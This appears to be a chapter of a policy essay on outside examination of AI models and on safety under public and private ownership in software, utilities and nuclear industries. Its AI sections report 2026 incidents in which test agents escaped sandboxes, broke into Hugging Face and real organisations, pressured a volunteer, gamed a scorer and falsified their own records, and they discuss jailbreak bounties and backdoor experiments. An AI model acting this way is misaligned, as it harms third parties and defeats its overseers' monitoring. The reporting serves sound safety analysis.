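**Paying outsiders.** Bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, come closest to a direct test. Matthew Finifter and colleagues reported in 2013 that, over about three years, outsiders in the Chrome and Firefox programmes found 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome's developers fixed and listed in public notices, and 24% of Firefox's. Each programme cost roughly as much as employing one more security specialist. Some of these flaws might have been found anyway, but the companies clearly thought them worth paying for. Browsers meet all five conditions unusually well. Outsiders can read most of the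 code, the programmes give them a motive and a place to send reports, and the developers can send a fix to most users within days.

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is the standard counterexample. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. In 2012 its developers released a version that was missing one check, which let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. The faulty code was public for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company each discovered the flaw. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but it had a handful of maintainers and very little money, and hardly anyone was reading the code carefully.

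After the scandal, companies began to pay for the work. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month as before and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The code had been just as open before 2014, so access alone had not been enough. The 91 discoveries also show that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked for more.

In the xz case, openness helped both the attacker and the engineer who found the backdoor. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 this person added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. They disguised part of it as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged releases, not in the public code that volunteers were most likely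 to read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft with no role in the project, noticed that logins took half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz before most systems had installed the new version.

Freund was an outsider who could trace the fault because he could inspect the software. But he found it by noticing odd behaviour, and luck played a large part. The attacker had also got in through the open project. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors are still in use, so we can't infer from one success how often this kind of scrutiny works.

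### Why a model is harder to examine and repair than a program

A programmer can spot the missing check by reading OpenSSL's faulty lines, but nobody could find a flaw in Apertus by reading its 70 billion weights, because no single weight represents a rule such as refusing to help with weapons. Examiners mostly have to run a model and judge its answers, much as Freund noticed the slow logins. They can also measure a model's internal activity as it runs, but researchers can so far interpret only part of it.

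Weights are still useful to an examiner, who can use them to test the model without the company's filters and make a million requests without having an account closed. The examiner can also retrain a copy to see whether the model could fulfil a request it refuses.

Flaws are also harder to repair in a model than in software, and the fix is rarely "obvious to someone", as Raymond expected it to be for software. A programmer can add the missing check and confirm that the attack no longer works. An AI developer usually retrains the model on examples of the bad request, paired with good answers. The model may then refuse that request and similar ones but still answer when the request is worded differently, because the dangerous knowledge is still there. Retraining also changes weights that affect other behaviour, so a repair can create new flaws, and examiners have to test the whole model again.

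Software and AI models differ most in who runs the flawed copy. When a program has a security hole, its users are the ones at risk, so they have a reason to install the fix. A criminal who uses an AI model to write malicious software benefits from its weak safeguards, so he has a reason to keep the old version. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a better model but can't take the first one back. Anderson's balance between attack and defence assumes that flaws are repaired promptly, which isn't true when people misuse published weights.

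Broad examination of open models should do more to reduce accidents than to reduce misuse, leaving aside what the developer learns for its next model. A hospital that runs an open model wants good medical advice from it, and will probably switch to a better version when one appears.

Published weights also make it harder to decide what to do after finding a flaw. In software security, the usual practice is to tell the developer privately and publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, which gives the developer a deadline to fix the flaw. A company that runs the model on its own computers can change the model or its filters within that period. But if the weights are public, a detailed report on how to get weapons advice from the model will be as useful to criminals after 90 days as on the first day.

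### Four levels of access

Examiners do not have to choose between a chat window and the full weights.

| Access | What an examiner can do | Who can take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Type requests and read the answers | Almost anyone | The company's filters hide some of the model's behaviour, and the company can close accounts |
| Deeper access under agreement | Test without filters, retrain copies on the company's computers, read training records, question staff | People whom the company or a public body approves | The company may choose friendly examiners or stop them from publishing |
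| Small "analog" model | Run, measure and retrain a smaller relative of the main model | Anyone with a few good processors | The large model may have flaws that the small one lacks |
| Full weights | Run, measure and retrain the model itself | Anyone with enough processors | Attackers get the same access, and nobody can withdraw it |

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) proposed the analog models in *Position*. Their proposal would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small version one to three months later, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The laboratory would train it on the same data and partly on the large model's outputs. The researchers estimate that a version with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, a tiny fraction of the large model's cost.

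The proposal depends on whether lessons from a small model apply to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues, who all work at the AI company Martian, cite some encouraging experiments. In one, researchers found an adjustment to a small model's internal activity that switched off a planted backdoor. When they translated the adjustment for two larger models with similar backdoors, the backdoors' success rate fell from almost 100% to below 5%. In another, adjustments carried over from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

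The larger model in these experiments was at most about eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas under the proposal it would be 20 to 200 times the size. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that behaviour unique to frontier models might not appear in small ones. Finding no flaws in the analog would therefore be poor evidence that the main model is safe, and the result would come too late to affect the release. Analog models seem more useful for developing tools and methods for examining models, which someone with deeper access could then try on the large model. Their weights would also be open, so the laboratory would have to check that each one was too weak to be dangerous.

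Giving approved examiners deeper access under agreement looks most promising for a model that criminals could badly misuse. Suppose 60 such examiners each have a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw, because they can work without filters and read the training records. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 70%. If 10,000 people with only a chat window each have a 0.005% chance, the chance that at least one finds it is 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small group with good access can outperform a crowd, even if the weights aren't made public.

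A group of 60 is more likely to share a blind spot than a larger one, especially if the company picks all of them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, which will be more useful if someone outside the companies chooses some of the evaluators. Including people who don't usually test AI, such as biologists, hospital security staff and speakers of less common languages, would also help. Anderson's experience with manufacturers that stayed silent suggests that any such agreement should also let examiners publish after a fixed period. Where full details would help criminals, examiners could still report that a serious flaw exists and whether the company has repaired it.

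Once a developer releases a model's full weights, it can't take access away from an examiner who finds something embarrassing, and no agreement can match that protection. Other researchers can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. Releasing the weights adds little risk when the model is as far behind the frontier as Apertus, but it would be reckless to attract examiners this way if the model had dangerous abilities that no public model has.

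### Examination without public ownership

None of the five conditions depends on who owns the model. A private company can pay outsiders to find flaws, admit evaluators or publish weights. A public laboratory can do the same, as the Swiss one did, or keep everything secret, as a classified government laboratory would. A country could therefore have public AI without broad scrutiny, or the reverse, although supporters of public AI often treat such scrutiny as one of its benefits.

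Public ownership might make some of the conditions easier to meet. A parliament that pays for a laboratory can demand access for examiners in return, and a laboratory with no customers to lose has less to fear from a bad report. But a state can have its own reasons to leave a flaw unfixed. According to Anderson, the US government preferred people to report vulnerabilities in some products to the authorities first, so that police and intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while. A government that owned a model skilled at breaking into computers might be tempted to do the same, and its officials might dislike embarrassing reports as much as company managers do.

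A law could impose the same terms on public and private developers. It could let an independent body choose some of the examiners, protect those who report in good faith, and require the developer to answer each serious report by a deadline. Outsiders would then have access, a way to report flaws, and some assurance of a reply. But they could only supply information, so the developer could still release the model without delay unless the law also gave somebody the power to act on their reports.

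## What outsiders have found in AI systems

Outsiders have found tens of thousands of ways to make AI models break their rules. But outside examiners were not the first to find out that AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations in 2026. A victim noticed one of the break-ins, and Anthropic's own staff discovered three more. OpenAI employees had seen warning signs weeks before anybody was harmed.

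### Competitions and paid bounties

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make eight developers' language models break their rules. Each person had 50 minutes and used a chat window. According to the organisers' transparency report (2024), they held more than 17,000 conversations and succeeded in about 15% of them. The developers already knew that their models made these kinds of mistakes, so the event mainly measured known weaknesses.

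A much larger competition in spring 2025 tested agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes 22 agents in 44 realistic roles, such as a medical assistant that must not show one patient another's records. Nearly 2,000 people competed for cash prizes and made 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

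About one attempt in 30 succeeded. Many of the 60,000 successful attacks exploited the same weakness, and an attack that worked on one company's model often worked on another's, so there were fewer than 60,000 separate flaws. The organisers then turned the strongest attacks into a test and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Developers already knew that agents were open to attacks like these, but they learned how little effort an attack takes and got examples to train against.

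Bounties give outsiders a narrower goal. In 2024 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. It offered a reward for a single "universal" jailbreak that would get past the filters on every forbidden question. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic then revised the filters so that they blocked fewer harmless requests, and in February 2025 it opened a demonstration to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the new filters. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

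The second group was larger but also attacked different filters, so it is unclear whether the extra people helped. The two rounds show why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety once the developer has changed the system.

Crowds are well suited to finding attacks because anyone with a chat window can try one, and a judge can quickly tell whether it worked. They are less likely to discover what a model does during days of unsupervised work, which was the problem in 2026.

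### Reporting a flaw

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found they could make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, and apparently nobody had reported the problem. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Blocking the kind of request that caused the leak was easy, but, as they pointed out, the memorised text was still in the model.

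Unlike this team, many people who find a flaw lack experience and don't know whom to contact. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that the arrangements for reporting flaws in AI are far behind those for ordinary software. Testing a model for dangerous answers can break its terms of service, so a researcher risks losing an account or being sued. When a flaw affects several companies' models, all of those companies need to know, but no organisation is responsible for telling them.

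Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for testers. They also want each company to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise legal protection to researchers who act in good faith. A shared centre would send each report to every company affected. These sensible proposals are borrowed from software security, where they have worked fairly well. No one knows how many serious flaws have gone unreported for lack of such a system, and they would be hard to count.

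### A government tester

AISI has much better access than a crowd, because companies let it test some models before release with the filters against misuse switched off. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. Nobody had asked for them, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

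Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a different simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order, with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. Someone who had seen only that result would have thought Astra was the safer model. This disagreement is some of the best evidence for having several examiners who design their own tests, although the attacks were simulated and the filters applied to customers' requests were off.

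AISI has no power to stop a release, and OpenAI began releasing Astra more than three weeks before the institute published its finding. It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew of this tendency when AISI found it.

### Who noticed first in July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Instead, many of them found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the order in which people noticed:

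- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** Another alert followed the crash of a service that agents used to install software. Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, took the service offline and removed their access. Testing resumed two days later.
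- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July.** A third alert revealed that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and told the company, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

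People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders directing the response on 5 July did not know it existed or why it mattered. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents eventually read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

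OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

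Hugging Face noticed the break-in because its security software, which uses a language model to sort warnings, connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind the attack. In late July, the company then published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) described four weeks before OpenAI published its own.

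Hugging Face learned about the agents as a victim rather than as an examiner looking for flaws, and only after they had done damage. It could close the holes in its own systems, rebuild its machines and replace stolen credentials, but it could not repair the agents or tell who was running them. Its openness about the attack still helped, since OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

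**Anthropic's three break-ins.** After OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs. They began on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day they had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems.

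The models had been told that they had no internet access and that everything they encountered was simulated. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, they did have access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package to a public library, and the package ran on 15 real computers. The library's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but the library's operators had no way to know that it came from an AI company's test.

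Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Without Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission, these break-ins might have stayed unknown for much longer.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that over the previous three days, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from its general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself.

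| Who was running the test | When the harmful activity began | Who noticed first | Did the people affected notice by themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | Hugging Face | Yes, within days |
| Anthropic | April | Anthropic's staff, in late July | No, in the two cases where Anthropic could ask |
| AISI | 25 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | One volunteer distrusted the code |

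AISI came closest to acting as an outside examiner that finds a flaw in a company's model. Anthropic had discovered four days earlier that Mythos 5 would attack real systems during a test, but AISI said it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. AISI made its discovery partly by accident, because it had left internet access open and set up some of the tasks incorrectly. It has since tightened its internet controls and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

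These incidents show a risk of wide scrutiny. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so each new group that tests a dangerous model adds another place where a test can escape. According to CyberScoop, a private cybersecurity firm has also reported that models it was testing exploited real systems on the internet. Every outside tester with an unfiltered model would need a secure test environment.

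### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its agents had behaved. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, talked to nine of its researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, along with the agents' written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

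About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI already knew about the attack, so the investigation was mainly useful for explaining it. Many agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check their records for cheating, so some tried to falsify those records. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of them small experiments. Such falsification is a concern for anyone who relies on these records to check a model's behaviour.

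The investigators' report was more accurate because they visited repeatedly and kept asking for more information. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that the set was incomplete and received a much broader one on their third visit. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

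OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover, and excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own investigation. The agreed questions were about the agents, so they left out why staff had let the run continue on 27 June, which may be the most important question for anyone deciding who should govern a laboratory.

The company could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.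 Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern.

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 very long records, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

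An examiner can avoid some of this dependence by using open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. METR had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until the company turned them off.

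According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of that data to learn what caused the behaviour. Some of this conflicts with containment. On 25 July, four days before METR's first visit, OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the attack. That was the safe choice, but it made what had happened harder to reproduce.

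### Evaluators inside the companies

After its September promise of employee-level access, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the laboratory.

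METR is a more independent choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

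These terms are noticeably better than those METR had at OpenAI in the summer. They also seem to have improved during negotiations, since Reuters reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. So far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

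Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

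OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The team's four questions include whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether it has already happened inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised, because each evaluator receives only what OpenAI thinks its task requires.

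Apollo's terms also allow it to publish what an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours. But in the July incident the crucial facts were what staff had seen in May and June and whom they had told, and an evaluator might have struggled to establish those without the company's help.

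Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

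The White House accord also promises external auditors, who usually check whether a company follows its own procedures, whereas evaluators test the models. An auditor could have helped OpenAI a great deal by asking in early July what had happened to the alert of 27 June. These arrangements are too new to have a track record. If Apollo started when it signed, its four months will end in March 2027.

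### What the published cases leave out

The agent competition counted failed attacks as well as successful ones, but most of the other evidence has no such count. A researcher who tests a model for a month and finds nothing seldom writes a paper about it, and a company is more likely to publicise a bounty that went well. The published cases therefore make outside examiners look more successful than they are. They also leave out harm that nobody has discovered. Three of the four break-ins described here were discovered only because Anthropic went looking, so there may well be others.

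None of these cases gave a company's staff and outsiders the same model, access and number of hours. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. These rates are not comparable, because AISI gave its agents open internet access by design, set some of them tasks that looked impossible, and counted failed attempts as well as break-ins. Different tests expose different behaviour, which is a reason to want several testers, but the results do not measure the testers' relative skill.

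The record on repairs is also mixed. OpenAI rebuilt the systems that its agents had broken into and now requires monitoring of all tests in which its stronger models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June. Changing how the models behave is harder. Two months after the break-in, AISI reported that Astra attacked targets outside its task over four times as often as Sol.

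### A study that would settle more of it

In a fair comparison, three teams would examine a finished model before its release: the developer's own testers, outsiders with the same access chosen by someone other than the developer, and outsiders with only a chat window. Each team would get 2,000 hours and the same pay, and none would see the others' results. Judges who did not know which team had reported a flaw would decide whether it was real, how serious it was and whether another team had also found it.

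The overlap between teams would give an estimate of how many flaws all of them had missed. Suppose the insiders find 40 serious flaws and the outsiders with equal access find 50, of which 20 are the same. The outsiders have then found half of the insiders' flaws. If they found half of all the others as well, the total is about

40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100.

The two teams together have found 70 flaws, so about 30 remain. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of remaining flaws is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of flaw. The developer could check for this by planting some flaws during training, as the Apertus team did with passages from old books, and counting how many each of the two teams finds.

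The developer would then have three months to make repairs, after which new testers would try reworded versions of every attack. The study should also record whether any outside finding delayed the release or changed its terms, because a finding improves safety only if it changes the model or the release decision.

At $150 an hour, each team would cost $300,000, which is less than the value of the free computing that METR used to investigate one incident. Persuading a company to take part would be harder. The company would have to show outsiders as much as it shows its own staff and let them publish a result that might embarrass it. A public laboratory such as the Swiss one could go first, since it has already published its weights, data and code. A trial there would show whether the method works, but the result might not hold for models as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

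## Safety under public and private ownership in other industries

No public laboratory has yet built a frontier model, but governments have run power stations, waterworks, bomb factories and spacecraft for decades, often under the same safety laws as private companies. Their behavior when safety required extra money or time is the closest available evidence of how a public AI developer would act.

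### Public and private plants under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned American facilities that do the same work. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants (11% publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% publicly owned) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities (89% publicly owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. They estimated the effect of public ownership after controlling for size, past violations, the state, the year, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county.

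| Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of the air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent violation of the air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at waterworks | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations at waterworks | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
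| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised a power plant's or hospital's chance of breaking air pollution rules in a given year by about one percentage point. A public water utility committed one more health violation every 50 years than a similar private one. It also committed about one more monitoring violation every five or six years, for example by failing to take samples or report results. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better guide to an owner's behavior, because a dirty river can cause a health violation even at a well-managed utility.

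The pattern isn't universal. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added every other kind of facility that reports to the federal government under the Clean Air Act. Public bodies may also have harder jobs, since governments often serve places that no company wants to serve.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation matters more for AI than the percentages. A private utility can usually recover the cost of a new filter from its customers, while a public one has to ask politicians for the money. A regulator that fines a city takes money from the people it is meant to protect, and it can't close the city's only waterworks. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal fights over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam. James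 Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that large public enterprises and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

In a 2008 study, by contrast, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec found little difference between public and private water systems. They looked at every community water system in the US from 1997 to 2003, including the small ones that the later study left out. Public systems exceeded contaminant limits slightly more often, and private systems broke monitoring rules slightly more often. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the two studies' results broadly agree after allowing for differences in method, but the monitoring results conflict. So public water systems seem to be no better than private ones at obeying safety law, and may be somewhat worse.

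Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, report that public bodies account for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act. A high share is to be expected, because towns own most of the large sewage works. They also find that a public body is more likely than a private one to be in breach, but warn that poor data prevent a full comparison. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky says that selling public plants is "not the only solution" and suggests giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

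### When reactors had to earn a profit

American nuclear power offers a good test of the profit motive, though not of public ownership. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Most of the sellers were also private, but state officials had set their prices to cover their costs, while the buyers earned only the market price. If profit makes owners careless, safety should have worsened at the reactors that were sold.

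Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at nuclear reactors that were sold. She compared the change at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that weren't sold, to exclude the effects of anything that affected the whole industry. Unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell. Such events are rare, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but Hausman found an improvement in several versions of the analysis. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

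Her explanation is that an idle reactor is expensive. At an assumed price of $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down. A company that depends on those sales has a strong reason to prevent faults that cause long shutdowns, while a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to its customers.

The improvement may be smaller than it first looked. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method, and found a much weaker effect that was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Neither side found that the sales made reactors less safe, which is the finding most relevant to the race argument.

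This finding may not hold outside North America. Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019) extended earlier work on reactors' reliability to the rest of the world and found that the effects of opening electricity markets varied widely, with the clearest successes in the US and Canada. Hausman notes that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it moves in the same direction as the risk of smaller events.

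In nursing homes, the profit motive has worked against safety. Atul Gupta and colleagues found that after private-equity firms bought American nursing homes, short-stay patients became about a tenth more likely to die during their stay or in the three months after it. The homes also cut nursing staff. A reactor's owner loses money as soon as a fault stops the reactor, but a nursing home's owner saves money by employing fewer nurses and may never have to pay for the harm that results.

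### Water and child deaths in Argentina

During the 1990s Argentina transferred about half of its public water companies, serving 28% of municipalities and almost 60% of the population, to private firms. The best-known study in favour of private ownership, *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2004), compared child mortality in these municipalities with child mortality in the rest. It covered 165,542 child deaths from 1990 to 1999, according to *Can privatization of the basic sanitation sector help combat child mortality?* (da Rosa Paula, 2020).

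Child mortality fell at the same rate in both groups until 1995. Most of the transfers took place after that, and mortality then fell faster where companies had taken over. Galiani and colleagues estimate that privatisation cut child mortality by about 8% overall and by 26% in the poorest areas. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, but deaths from causes unrelated to water did not. A general improvement in local hospitals or incomes should have reduced both, which makes it a less likely explanation.

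Argentina's public water companies had been short of money for decades. In the 1980s the government's deficit averaged about 9% of national income, and it invested little in pipes. The new private owners could borrow abroad, and the water network grew most in poor districts. Regulators could also check water quality, pressure and repair times, which made it harder for the firms to save money by providing worse service. The study is strong evidence that investment by regulated companies can do better than neglect by a nearly bankrupt state, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with a well-funded public owner.

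In 2009, George Clarke, Katrina Kosec and Scott Wallsten cast some doubt on the explanation. Using household surveys from Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil, they found that more homes gained water connections after privatisation, but connections rose in much the same way where services stayed public. They did not study deaths, so their findings don't refute the 8% figure. In 2006, the Argentine government cancelled the largest contract, in Buenos Aires, complaining of missed investments and poor water quality.

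Evidence from England supports public provision. Benjamin Goodair and Aaron Reeves (2022) followed 173 local bodies that bought health care for the National Health Service between 2013 and 2020. When a body spent one percentage point more of its budget on for-profit providers, deaths from treatable conditions in its area rose by 0.38% the next year. They linked 557 additional deaths to the increase in outsourcing. Contracts were not assigned at random, and areas that outsourced more may have differed in other ways, so the evidence of cause and effect is weaker than in Argentina. However, the study compares public and for-profit providers directly.

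### The bomb factories

The US government built its first nuclear weapons plants during the Manhattan Project and put them under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1947. Companies such as General Electric and Dow Chemical ran most of the plants, and the government paid the companies' costs and protected them against legal claims. The commission set its own safety rules, inspected its own sites and kept much of what it found secret.

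The plants at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for bombs. In their early decades they released some 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it before 1952. The iodine settled on grass, cows ate it, and local children drank the milk. In December 1949 the operators released about 8,000 curies on purpose, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plants from a distance. Nobody told the neighbours, who learned of it in 1986, when the government gave in to pressure from journalists and local groups and published 19,000 pages of records. A federal study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, although the doses were hard to reconstruct after so long.

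The damage to the ground is easier to establish. Hanford has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, and more than a third are known or suspected to have leaked. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made plutonium parts. Its operator, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, and cleaning up the site cost about $7 billion. Davies and Probst call the government's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. By the early 2020s, the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining clean-up of these sites would cost more than $500 billion.

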